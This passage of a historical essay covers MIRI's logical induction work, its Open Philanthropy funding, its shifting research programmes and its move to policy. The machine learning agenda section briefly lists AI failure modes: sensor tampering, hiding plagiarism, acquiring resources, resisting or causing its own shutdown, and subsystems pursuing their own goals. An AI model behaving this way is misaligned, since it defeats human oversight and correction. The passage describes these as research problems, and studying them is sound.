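The same requirement makes the market learn from frequencies. Suppose that each day the market prices a new statement of the form "this digit of pi is a 7", always about a digit too distant to calculate in time. If every share costs 5 cents, a trader can buy one share in each of 100 statements for $5. About ten of the digits will turn out to be 7s, so the shares pay about $10 and the trader makes about $5. After 10,000 shares it has made about $500, and it can continue indefinitely.

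The trader has to limit its risk, because the answers arrive late and many of its unsettled shares might turn out to be worthless. It can do this by holding at most one unsettled share at a time. Its profits then grow more slowly but still without limit, since someone eventually calculates every digit.

A trader could therefore exploit a market that kept returning to 5 cents, or even 9 cents, though at 9 cents the profit would be only about $1 per hundred shares. At 15 cents, a trader could profit by selling, collecting $15 per hundred shares and paying out about $10. The price of each new statement must therefore approach 10 cents and stay there until the digit is calculated, when it moves to $1 or zero.

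This assumes that no efficient trader can pick out digits that are 7s more often, or less often, than one time in ten. If one could, it would profit even at 10 cents, and the market's prices would have to adjust to that pattern too.

#### Finding the prices

Prices and traders' behaviour depend on each other. For example, a statement can refer to its own price, as in "this statement costs less than 50 cents today". Below 50 cents it is true and traders should buy, while at 50 cents or more it is false and they should sell. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would settle the market.

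The paper avoids this by allowing only strategies that change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must therefore do neither at some price in between.

Each day, the algorithm adds more traders from a list of all efficiently computable traders to one combined trader, limiting how much each can lose. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, but the chosen prices prevent this.

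### What the theorem guarantees

Garrabrant and his co-authors collected 17 properties that researchers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, that a computer can run it and that no efficient trader can exploit it, and proved that ten more follow. This was a good answer to the reviewer who had asked why anyone should accept the conditions in *Inductive Coherence*, because most of the desirable properties now came from one requirement that people could judge for themselves. Their approach resembles a classic argument for ordinary probability theory, that a person whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets certain to lose money.

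Garrabrant and his co-authors also showed that the market can learn to predict theorems long before anyone has proved them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs. Running the program on a single input proves it for that input, but may take a million days. The logical inductor eventually becomes almost certain by day *n* that the output for the *n*th input is 0, 1 or 2, however long the calculation would take. They compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's claims before he could prove them.

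A logical inductor also develops accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. In 2016 one of the technical advisers had expected that a reasoner that used probabilities would do this, and MIRI wanted a mathematical account of it. *Logical Induction* largely provided one for this kind of self-trust. That was real progress on MIRI's problem, though it also supports the adviser's view that the obstacle came from insisting on proof.

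### What it leaves out

The theorem guarantees that the prices eventually become good but doesn't give a day by which they will, which is a serious weakness. The paper proves that no program can calculate such a day in general. Suppose a program could give a deadline for any theorem's price to pass 99 cents, another for 99.9 cents, and so on. The price of a statement that isn't a theorem always settles below $1, so it would miss one of these deadlines. A program could then tell theorems from non-theorems by waiting for either a proof or a missed deadline, something no program can do in general.

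A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* had complained that someone who used an early probability to make a decision couldn't know how close it was to its final value. That complaint applies here too, because an AI system has to act on particular days and the theorem doesn't guarantee that its probabilities are good on any of them.

The paper calls the algorithm's running time "abysmal" and states that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". But it suggests taking a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders as an experiment, finding roughly stable prices with standard methods, and seeing whether the result respects logical patterns in practice.

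The method has two other gaps that matter for MIRI's agenda:

- It cannot decide what to think about. Someone who cares about one conjecture has no obvious way to make the algorithm concentrate on it.
- It has no guarantee of sensible answers about what would follow from something provably false, which decision theory needs.

### Reception and later work

Daniel Dewey and Paul Christiano were the first to review the result for Open Philanthropy, and it did not persuade either of them of MIRI's agenda. Dewey published his doubts about HRAD ten months after the paper appeared, and in the discussion that followed Christiano still thought that work on logical uncertainty could wait.

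*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) presented a shorter version of the work. Later research that drew on the work was also theoretical. When MIRI (2020) asked its researchers for highlights of their year, Abram Demski chose his essay "Radical Probabilism". He said one could see the essay as merely an explanation of logical induction, but he thought it pointed to an important shift in perspective.

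In related work from 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel presented infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. It took up a problem raised in 2016 by a technical adviser, who had wanted MIRI to assume that a system's models were all wrong in some way. Kosoy and Appel also published a paper on optimal estimators in the *Journal of Applied Logics* in 2020. Judging by its title, it was a later version of *Optimal Predictors*, the draft that had divided the 2016 reviewers.

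### The 2017 grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, with Nick Beckstead again as the investigator. Open Philanthropy said it was renewing and increasing its support earlier than it had expected, and gave two main reasons.

One reason for the larger grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. The researcher was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation, both in the field and with at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The other reason was that it had since made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI.

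Open Philanthropy remained "skeptical of the value of MIRI's research" on balance, given its advisers' opinions and arguments. But it now saw a much stronger case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It said it would not generally make such a grant because of one review alone, and that it also gave weight to MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, its distinctive perspective and the values the two organisations shared.

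#### Was one reviewer enough?

One enthusiastic review is weak evidence if a funder has asked many people. As a hypothetical example, suppose a worthless line of research would still excite 5% of outstanding researchers. A funder that asked ten of them independently would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many people it had asked about logical induction. It also didn't name the reviewer or quote the review in its account of the grant, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer praised the mathematics or its relevance to safe AI.

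There were still good reasons to take the review seriously. The academics who reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016 had never seen logical induction, so the new review was evidence about a stronger piece of work. One well-qualified supporter can also make a research programme with a small chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe considerably more attractive, even if success remains unlikely, and Open Philanthropy wasn't trying to decide whether MIRI was probably right. Dewey's 10% estimate for HRAD is compatible with this reasoning, although he had been ambivalent about funding more of it at MIRI.

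The increase in funding was also smaller than the totals suggest. The new grant came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 grant but still below the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had considered and rejected. Open Philanthropy gave more partly because it was less worried about endorsing MIRI. The amount also depended on MIRI's plans. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), it was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year from 2018 to 2020.

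Open Philanthropy made the increase conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere, because it usually avoided providing more than 50% of an organisation's funding. MIRI (2017) reported that its fundraiser that December passed its final target, whereas the campaign a year earlier had raised $589,248 towards a goal of $750,000 before later donors made up the difference.

The review was therefore a reasonable basis for renewing the grant, but not for confidence about what the money would fund. Open Philanthropy gave general support, which MIRI could spend on any of its work. MIRI began its mostly unpublished new research directions in the same year, so much of the money would pay for a different programme from the one the reviewer had praised.

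### The grants of 2019 and 2020

After a separate $150,000 grant to help programmers and other technical people retrain for AI safety work, Open Philanthropy began using a committee to decide how much to give several of its largest grantees in the effective altruism community. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that the members were its own staff and trusted outside advisers. They read material from the organisations, discussed how much more money each could use, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it. Open Philanthropy then averaged the votes.

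The committee's first round gave MIRI $2,112,500 over two years in February 2019. Open Philanthropy added $540,000 that November, bringing the total to $2,652,500, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. This was in addition to the 2017 grant, which still had a payment left. The planned activities included alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops and internships.

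The next grant was $7,703,750 over two years. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* dates it to February 2020, and MIRI (2020) announced it in April as its largest grant to date. About $6.24 million came from Open Philanthropy's main funders. The other $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo, and other funders covered his share.

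For both grants, Open Philanthropy said only that its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little, and that the committee's combined judgement had set the amount. It had explained the $500,000 grant of 2016 at length, but gave the public almost no reasoning for one 15 times as large. The average of the members' votes doesn't show whether they had come to think more highly of MIRI's research or simply thought a growing organisation needed more money.

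Together with the last payment of the 2019 grant, the new funding came to $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021. MIRI estimated this at roughly 60% of its predicted budgets, above the limit Open Philanthropy had usually tried to keep to.

The 2020 grant is the latest general support for MIRI listed on Open Philanthropy's grant pages, so Open Philanthropy's regular funding of MIRI appears to have ended with 2021. The committee closed in February 2022, and two of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking teams took over its work. The grant pages give no reason why the grant wasn't renewed. MIRI may not have needed a renewal, since it said in 2025 that generous support in 2020 and 2021 had let it go six years without a fundraiser. The lack of a renewal is therefore poor evidence that Open Philanthropy had lost faith in MIRI.

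### MIRI's budget and other donors

The table compares Open Philanthropy's support with MIRI's budget for years when both figures are available. The 2018 and 2019 figures use the conservative estimate that MIRI gave in 2017.

| Year | MIRI's budget | From Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.8–2 million (forecast) | $500,000 |
| 2018 | About $2.5 million (2017 estimate) | $1.4 million |
| 2019 | About $2.5 million (2017 estimate) | About $2.3 million, plus the $540,000 added in November |
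| 2020 | Slightly over $7.4 million (year-end estimate) | $4.38 million |
| 2021 | $6–7.5 million (forecast) | $4.38 million |

The 2017 estimate was conservative, since MIRI spent about three times as much in 2020. Some of that paid for moving staff and other precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic, but MIRI had planned to spend about $6.8 million even without them.

Open Philanthropy provided more than two thirds of MIRI's income in 2020. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000, and all other donors together gave about $1.1 million. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, another funder of work on catastrophic risks, gave $300,000, down from $600,000 in 2019 and half what MIRI had expected.

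MIRI later funded itself largely from its reserves. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Revenue* (2026), an automated check of MIRI's tax filings, puts its 2024 income at $1.5 million. The same site's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — Annual Cash Burn* (2026) puts its spending that year at $6.5 million. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and to have $10 million left at year's end if it raised nothing more. Its median forecast for spending in 2026 was $8 million.

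MIRI returned to public fundraising in December 2025 with a target of $6 million. The campaign raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money, and was still MIRI's largest ever. Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI said the campaign and these gifts had roughly tripled its reserves. Moskovitz's fortune had also paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, but MIRI listed the new gift under his own name.

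## What MIRI gave up between 2017 and 2026

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI general support, and the work this money could pay for changed several times. MIRI gave up four different things over about seven years, often dropping one programme while continuing another.

| Line of work | Began | Share of MIRI's effort | Scaled back | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations agenda | 2013 | Main research programme until May 2016, then about half of the research | From 2017, when it stopped being the largest programme | The team left at the end of June 2024 |
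| Machine learning agenda | May 2016 | About half of the research | 2017 | No formal end; its leader left by July 2017 |
| 2017 research directions | Early 2017 | Largest research programme until 2020 | December 2020 | Some small-scale work continued in 2021 and 2022 |
| Technical alignment research as the main activity | 2013 | Most of the organisation | Late 2020 and 2021 | 2023, when policy and communications took over |

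### The machine learning agenda

In May 2016, MIRI announced its machine learning agenda and said that Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, who made up half of its team, would spend most of their time on it for at least a year (MIRI 2016). In an August strategy update, MIRI (2016) said the new agenda made up about half of its research effort. Taylor was in charge, and Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey were also going to contribute.

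The agenda asked what alignment would require if methods like those of 2016 led to AI as capable as people. It concentrated on systems that carry out limited tasks, as opposed to systems that try to improve the whole world, and it had eight problems:

- A classifier should notice when its training examples don't settle a case. If it has seen tanks only under cloudy skies and empty fields only in sunshine, it should ask a person about a tank in sunshine.
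- A system should tell its human judges what they need to know about its work, such as whether it plagiarised a story.
- A system that learns to imitate people should do so in every respect, including those that an automatic checker can't detect.
- A system that learns a concept from examples should avoid extreme versions of it. After studying 100 burritos, it shouldn't make a tiny one because tiny ones are cheap.
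- A system's goal should be about the world and not about its own sensors. Otherwise it could succeed by fooling its camera into showing a strawberry.
- A system should avoid large side effects, such as tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials when someone asks it to build a house.
- Designers should be able to tell a system not to try too hard.
- A system should have no incentive to gather extra resources, or to cause or prevent its own shutdown.

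Some of these problems restated older ones. The strawberry example replaces the diamond example that Soares and Fallenstein had written about in 2014, and Yudkowsky had used the off switch as his example of progress. Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky supplied many of the first ideas, and MIRI also thanked Christopher Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt for discussing them. All four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers therefore had some part in the agenda, which the funder considered too new to review. In July, MIRI published a full account of the problems by Taylor, Yudkowsky, LaVictoire and Critch.

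By MIRI's own assessment, its machine learning work went slowly. Soares scored progress in each research area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and most of the machine learning work fell under error tolerance or value specification. He had expected both areas to score a 3 for 2016, but MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) gave error tolerance a 1 and value specification a 2. Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction together got a 5. For 2017, he predicted a 1 for both error tolerance and value specification.

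By then Taylor was already working on another project with Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, studying how a reasoning method like Solomonoff's could produce subprograms with goals of their own. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, and that Eisenstat, Marcello Herreshoff, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski had joined.

MIRI confirmed the change much later, in its *2017 in review* (2018). It had reduced its focus on the machine learning agenda in 2017, having found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other research, and the agenda's researchers had moved on to other projects on good terms. MIRI held a workshop on the agenda that year and still revisited the problems regularly. It never closed the agenda, but let it lapse after little more than a year as a major programme.

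### The 2017 research directions

In the April 2017 update, MIRI also said it would spend the year on new directions that were "very preliminary and exploratory". It planned to keep this work private until at least late 2017, and to decide in the autumn how much effort to put into it. By December it had decided to expand, and wanted to hire about ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers. It had just hired the first two, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton.

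MIRI's *2018 Update* (November 2018) gave the fullest public description of the work. The ideas came from Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun an earlier version about three years before. The most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Gradient descent makes many small changes to the numbers inside a network, each meant to reduce its errors. It works for a huge range of tasks, but nobody chooses how the finished network will solve them, and the result is hard to understand. MIRI wanted an equally general method that produced systems people could understand and align from the start.

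The two other themes MIRI named were finding parts of thinking that could be made transparent without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI, and running experiments on alignment problems deeper than any researchers had yet tried in software. The staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and often thought about the code in terms of type theory, which classifies the objects that a program or proof can use.

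MIRI did not expect its methods to compete soon with ordinary machine learning at tasks such as recognising pictures of cats, and it guessed that most outsiders would find the work of only academic interest. It judged results by how much they reduced its own confusion. Because MIRI kept the technical details private, outsiders can describe the programme's purpose but not much of what it found.

MIRI did mention one result from the older agenda. While working mainly on the new directions, Soares came across a solution to the original version of the problem of a program that must trust its successors. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and MIRI still listed it as forthcoming in its fundraising post at the end of 2018.

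Hiring was slower than MIRI had hoped. At the end of 2018 it had two more research staff than a year earlier. By May 2019 it had three more, counting Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). MIRI then thought it was more likely to make six to eight hires by the end of 2019 than the ten it had originally hoped for.

### Keeping results private

MIRI extended the privacy of its exploratory work to most of its research, including much of the work outside its new directions. In the November 2018 post, it called this research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that a result would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI explicitly decided to release it, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

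MIRI mainly worried that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. It illustrated the uncertainty with two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower limits instead of single numbers. If a square's sides are between 1.9 and 2.1 metres long, its area is between 3.61 and 4.41 square metres. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's discoveries were like that, it should publish them widely. Probability theory alone can't recognise a cat in a picture, but it was central to discovering machine learning methods that can. MIRI didn't know which of the two its work would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

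Researchers, including Soares, reported that this uncertainty also made them hold back from ideas whose risks they hadn't yet thought through. When MIRI set up retreats and rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared, people said they could think more freely. The rule let them have an idea first and worry about its safety only when someone wanted to publish it. MIRI also wanted to save the time it spent explaining early ideas, which it didn't think were much use to outsiders yet.

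MIRI acknowledged the drawbacks of secrecy. It would find it harder to recruit people, judge candidates, get useful feedback from other scientists, and show donors that its work deserved support. Keeping secrets would also take effort and strain relationships. Researchers elsewhere would lose the chance to build on its results, though Soares wasn't very worried about that. MIRI expected the drawbacks to be "substantial" but thought the research would still go faster overall.

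The rule made MIRI much harder to assess, because outsiders couldn't read most of its research. Two years earlier, in 2016, Open Philanthropy had wanted a case for that research that was easier to evaluate. MIRI could still have shown the research to a few people in confidence, as it had done with logical induction.

### The announcement of December 2020

MIRI said in December 2019 that it was making "steady progress" on the 2017 directions, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's update for 2020, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether it had failed because of the theory, how MIRI had carried it out, or the difficulty of the subject.

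Soares didn't claim to have shown that the approach couldn't work, and he and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the underlying theory. Some staff tried to rescue the work, some moved to different experiments, and some left MIRI. MIRI didn't say how many did each.

MIRI had no replacement ready for the 2017 programme. It considered hosting several unrelated approaches, committing to one entirely new one, or reusing parts of the 2017 work in another form. In its later account of 2021 and 2022, MIRI mentioned only "smaller-scale support" for that programme.

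#### Not the programme that Open Philanthropy reviewed

Rob Bensinger of MIRI said in an online discussion that MIRI was scaling back the directions it had taken up in early 2017 and was still pursuing the projects linked to agent foundations. He was correcting some readers who took the announcement to mean that MIRI was giving up agent foundations.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reviewers read mathematical papers about logical uncertainty and reflective reasoning. The programme that Soares declared a failure in 2020 relied much more on software, and MIRI began it after the reviews were finished. Fallenstein's earlier version existed in 2016, but it wasn't among the five results they examined. Soares was therefore not conceding that the reviewers had been right about those results.

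The two programmes had a good deal in common. In 2018 MIRI described the new work as the same sort of problem approached from new angles, and warned engineers that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't like the new work either. People who doubted in 2016 that MIRI could find an alternative to mainstream machine learning can fairly cite the new work's failure as support, but it is very weak evidence about whether *Inductive Coherence* or the HOL paper was any good.

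### Agent foundations from 2017 to 2022

MIRI went on hiring for agent foundations while it built up the new programme. Eisenstat, Demski and Benson-Tilsen all joined the research staff in 2017, and Garrabrant reorganised the agenda that year into four problems. MIRI scored its public results in three of them on Soares's scale:

| Problem | What it asks | Progress in 2017 (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
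| Decision theory | How can an agent that is part of the world compare actions when it will take only one of them? | 3 (3) |
| Embedded world-models | How can a reasoner model a world that is bigger than itself and contains it? | 2 (2) |
| Robust delegation | How can an agent hand over a task to a successor, perhaps a smarter one, and trust the result? | 4 (1) |
| Subsystem alignment | How can designers stop parts of a system from pursuing goals of their own? | New, so no score |

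The first three cover most of what Open Philanthropy had reviewed as HRAD, under different names. For example, the problem of how a program can trust its successors now fell under robust delegation. Bensinger also described the new list as mostly the old agenda plus subsystem alignment.

MIRI illustrated that fourth problem with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but eventually produced people, who have their own aims and invented birth control. Similarly, a search for a capable system through training might produce a system whose goal only happened to match its designers' goal during training.

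Garrabrant and Demski introduced all four problems to a wider audience in *Embedded Agency*. MIRI reported no comparable change of mind about this research in 2020. It chose two pieces of theory, infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, as its most interesting public work that year.

Most models of an agent assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its environment, with actions going out and observations coming back. Garrabrant wanted the boundary to depend on how someone chooses to divide up a situation. A Cartesian frame is roughly a table with a row for each thing the agent might do, a column for each way everything else might be, and the resulting world in each cell. One situation can have many such tables. A football team could be the agent in one, and a single player could be the agent in another, with the rest of the team as part of the environment. This lets researchers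 say when one agent is part of another, which the usual model doesn't.

So the agenda that Open Philanthropy had doubted in 2016 lasted longer than both programmes that MIRI started after it. But according to MIRI, the agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI made no effort to expand it.

### From research to policy

MIRI gradually moved away from technical research in general. In an update at the end of 2024, it said the cuts began in late 2020 and 2021. Its annual spending fell by about 30% between 2020 and 2022, from $7.7 million to $5.4 million. These figures cover all of MIRI's spending, so they are only a rough guide to how much research it lost.

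During those two years MIRI's leaders mainly looked for better plans, talked with other people working on AI risk, and wrote about why they thought the situation looked so bad. They also helped set up a shared office for other organisations, including the AI safety group Redwood Research. MIRI published no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024, when it told readers that its new top priority was "broad public communication and policy change".

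It had made this change during 2023 and announced it in January 2024, in a strategy update by its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon. MIRI now had three objectives:

1. Policy: to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, until they know much more about how to control it.
2. Communications: to explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the first objective.
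3. Research: to keep funding a range of projects, some of them on alignment and others in support of the policy work.

If governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. It expected policy and communications to matter more than research from then on, because it had lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time and had been encouraged by the public's reaction to warnings about AI.

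Lisa Thiergart, a staff member who had commented on a draft of the update, added a dissenting note to it. She accepted that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength in the medium and long term. She wanted more experimental work and more attention to safety standards, and suggested that MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that regulators needed.

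In the January update, Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding the research team. Within six months, MIRI no longer had an agent foundations team.

### The agent foundations team leaves

On 14 June 2024, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results soon enough.

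MIRI said it had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under "fiscal sponsorship", in which an established charity receives and manages money for a project that has no legal organisation of its own. MIRI already had this arrangement with AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop. It eventually decided that a complete separation made the most sense.

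Demski also lost his job. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (8 August 2024), he put it more bluntly than MIRI, writing that the organisation had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of work for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year on the discussions that led to the decision, and later on grant applications and looking for work. The decision therefore took months, and MIRI must have been discussing the team's future around the time it published its new strategy or soon after.

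The team had no new organisation ready when it left. A commenter on MIRI's announcement who was helping the researchers said they hadn't agreed on a leader or a common agenda. The commenter expected most of them to work on their own projects at first, under an umbrella organisation that would handle the administration, and thought they would be better off somewhere that believed in their work. In August Demski still had no funding, but he was going back to research.

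MIRI had stopped funding agent foundations research but wished the team well. A MIRI staff member wrote in the same discussion that the leadership didn't have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, though the staff member personally thought it did more good than harm. Other people have since continued the research too, including Richard Ngo, who was working on it in 2026.

### MIRI in late 2026

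MIRI now works mainly on policy and public communication. At the end of 2025 it said its communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and that it planned to hire more. The team's main project that year was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Soares and Yudkowsky argue that nobody should build smarter-than-human AI with anything like present methods.

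A separate technical governance team works out how governments could enforce a halt. It has studied whether governments could monitor the chips needed to train the most advanced systems, and has drafted an international agreement with notes on its clauses. This work is technical, but it deals with stopping dangerous AI rather than making AI safe.

In June 2024 a MIRI staff member expected the institute to sponsor more alignment research, but 18 months later it was still doing only a little in-house.

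## How far outside criticism drove the change

There is little public evidence that outside criticism caused any of MIRI's major changes of direction. MIRI's leaders mostly gave other reasons, such as rapid progress in AI and slow progress in their own research. A reviewer did get MIRI to correct a proof, and some critics contributed ideas to one of its programmes, but MIRI often moved away from what its critics wanted. MIRI discussed its research with Open Philanthropy largely in private, so criticism may have had more influence than outsiders can see.

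### What counts as uptake

Whether the critics were right is a separate question from whether MIRI heeded them. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers might have been right that HRAD wouldn't help with deep learning even if MIRI dropped it for an unrelated reason, and MIRI might have followed their advice even if it was bad. Uptake means that an organisation changes what it does or believes because of a criticism. A change that agrees with the criticism isn't enough to show uptake, since MIRI and its critics were watching the same progress in AI and could have reached the same conclusion independently.

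The correction of the faulty proof in the paper on delays is a clear example of outside criticism leading to a change. An anonymous reviewer identified specific gaps, Soares conceded that the proof was lax, and Jessica Taylor and her co-authors repaired it, partly as the reviewer had suggested. They are very unlikely to have made the same repairs at the same time without the review.

MIRI's larger decisions are much harder to trace to outside criticism. Deep learning was doing so well in 2016 that MIRI might have started a machine learning agenda even if it wasn't listening to the advisers. If, to use invented figures, the chance of its doing so was 90% if it was listening and 80% if it wasn't, then someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should put the chance that MIRI was listening at only 53% after learning that it started the agenda. A decision that made little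 sense except as a response to a critic would be much better evidence.

### Three explanations

The case that criticism moved MIRI starts with the advisers' view that HRAD was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. In August 2016, MIRI presented a machine learning agenda that made similar assumptions, namely that future AI might be much like present machine learning and that AGI might arrive within 20 years. A month later, Open Philanthropy's criticism that MIRI had very little hands-on experience of machine learning became public. By April 2017, MIRI was advertising for software engineers to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning. In 2024, it stopped funding the theoretical research that the advisers had doubted. MIRI might have gradually accepted the criticism without announcing it.

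However, MIRI's leaders hardly ever mentioned a critic when they publicly explained their major decisions. They had also considered some of the changes before the review. Benja Fallenstein began an early version of the 2017 programme in about 2015. MIRI (2017) recalled in its fundraising appeal that in 2015 it had said it might run several research programmes at once after it could support a larger team.

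Criticism could also have influenced MIRI indirectly, through years of discussion rather than any single review, because the advisers were MIRI's colleagues as well as its critics. Christiano supplied early ideas for the machine learning agenda, and the other three discussed it with MIRI. Steinhardt and Amodei had discussed MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser as early as October 2013. The advisers' research and Open Philanthropy's grants also shaped the wider field, which could have changed the circumstances in which MIRI made its decisions.

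### The reasons MIRI gave

#### 2016 and 2017

In May 2016, MIRI explained its machine learning agenda by saying that recent progress in deep learning suggested fairly simple methods inspired by neural networks could be very powerful and general. It also expected this work to be easier to share with machine learning researchers than its work on logical uncertainty or game theory. In August, MIRI added that the agenda might encourage more of those researchers to work on alignment. This would have reduced MIRI's isolation from the field, which Open Philanthropy also criticised, but MIRI didn't attribute the idea to anyone outside the organisation.

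MIRI gave a different reason in April 2017, when it announced its exploratory research. Its senior staff now thought AGI was likely to arrive sooner than they had expected. AI research was attracting more money and talent, and leading companies openly aimed at AGI. Within a few months, AlphaGo had also gone from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best. Existing methods had met surprisingly few obstacles in Go, so MIRI thought AI might need fewer new ideas to match people in other areas. It still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035.

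Earlier AGI would probably have more in common with the machine learning of 2017, the case in which the advisers thought HRAD least useful. This is where MIRI's stated reasons are closest to the review. But MIRI said it had already been moving in this direction "for various reasons", and it supported its new estimate with events in AI, not with anything the reviewers had written.

#### 2020 to 2024

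In December 2020, Soares wrote that he and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the 2017 directions, partly because the work was going too slowly. He thought the whole field was working to a deadline, so researchers whose work was too slow should switch to something with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems. Soares was unsure whether to blame the theory, MIRI's execution or the difficulty of the subject, whereas a critic who thought MIRI's approach was misconceived would have blamed the theory.

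MIRI also partly credited the change to its working arrangements during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many of its researchers had moved in together in fairly rural areas, and they found that they got feedback faster, ran more experiments on the questions that mattered most to their plans, and changed direction more often as a result. MIRI described its move away from the 2017 programme as the biggest of these changes in direction.

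In an online discussion in 2022, Rob Bensinger extended the explanation to MIRI's other research. He said Soares and Yudkowsky thought some of that research was producing results, but too slowly to matter much to humanity's survival. He warned that neither had checked his account. MIRI gave much the same reason in 2024 for parting with the agent foundations team, so a lack of time explains the end of both programmes. By then, its researchers had come to expect AGI quite soon. In an autumn 2023 poll, their median estimate was nine years, or about 2032, though one of them expected it to take 52 years.

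Malo Bourgon gave three reasons for the turn to policy in 2023:

- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected.
- The public and policymakers responded better than MIRI expected to warnings about extinction. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week.
- Well-known AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had begun to take the danger more seriously in public. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared it to pandemics and nuclear war.

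Bourgon also attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. All of this came from outside MIRI, but it was mostly encouragement, and none of it was criticism of MIRI's research.

#### How much MIRI's silence shows

MIRI didn't credit its critics with changing its research. Organisations seldom do, but the omission means more in MIRI's case because it has been unusually willing to admit faults and has credited outsiders with influencing it in other ways. In 2017, MIRI said that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had caused it to spend less time on outreach to AI researchers in general and more on close work with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind. The four technical advisers all co-wrote that paper. If their doubts about HRAD had also changed MIRI's research, it isn't clear why MIRI would not have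 said so.

### Timing

MIRI announced the machine learning agenda on 4 May 2016, while the review was still under way and four months before Open Philanthropy published it. The published criticism therefore can't have caused the change. Private conversations with the advisers could have, but nobody has said they did.

MIRI's April 2017 update came seven months after Open Philanthropy's review, soon enough that the review could have influenced it. The update came three months before Dewey's essay, but MIRI's staff had probably already heard most of his objections from him in person.

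By December 2020, the reviews were more than four years old. The delay doesn't rule out some influence, because a criticism can become more convincing as evidence accumulates. But by then MIRI had also started, expanded and given up a whole programme, and its experience of that programme is a much more direct explanation for the change.

The agent foundations team left almost eight years after the reviews. In the meantime, MIRI hired three more people in 2017 who went on to work on this research, and it kept the team at full size in 2021 and 2022. It would have had no reason to do either if the reviews had convinced it that the research was a mistake.

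### What MIRI did instead of following advice

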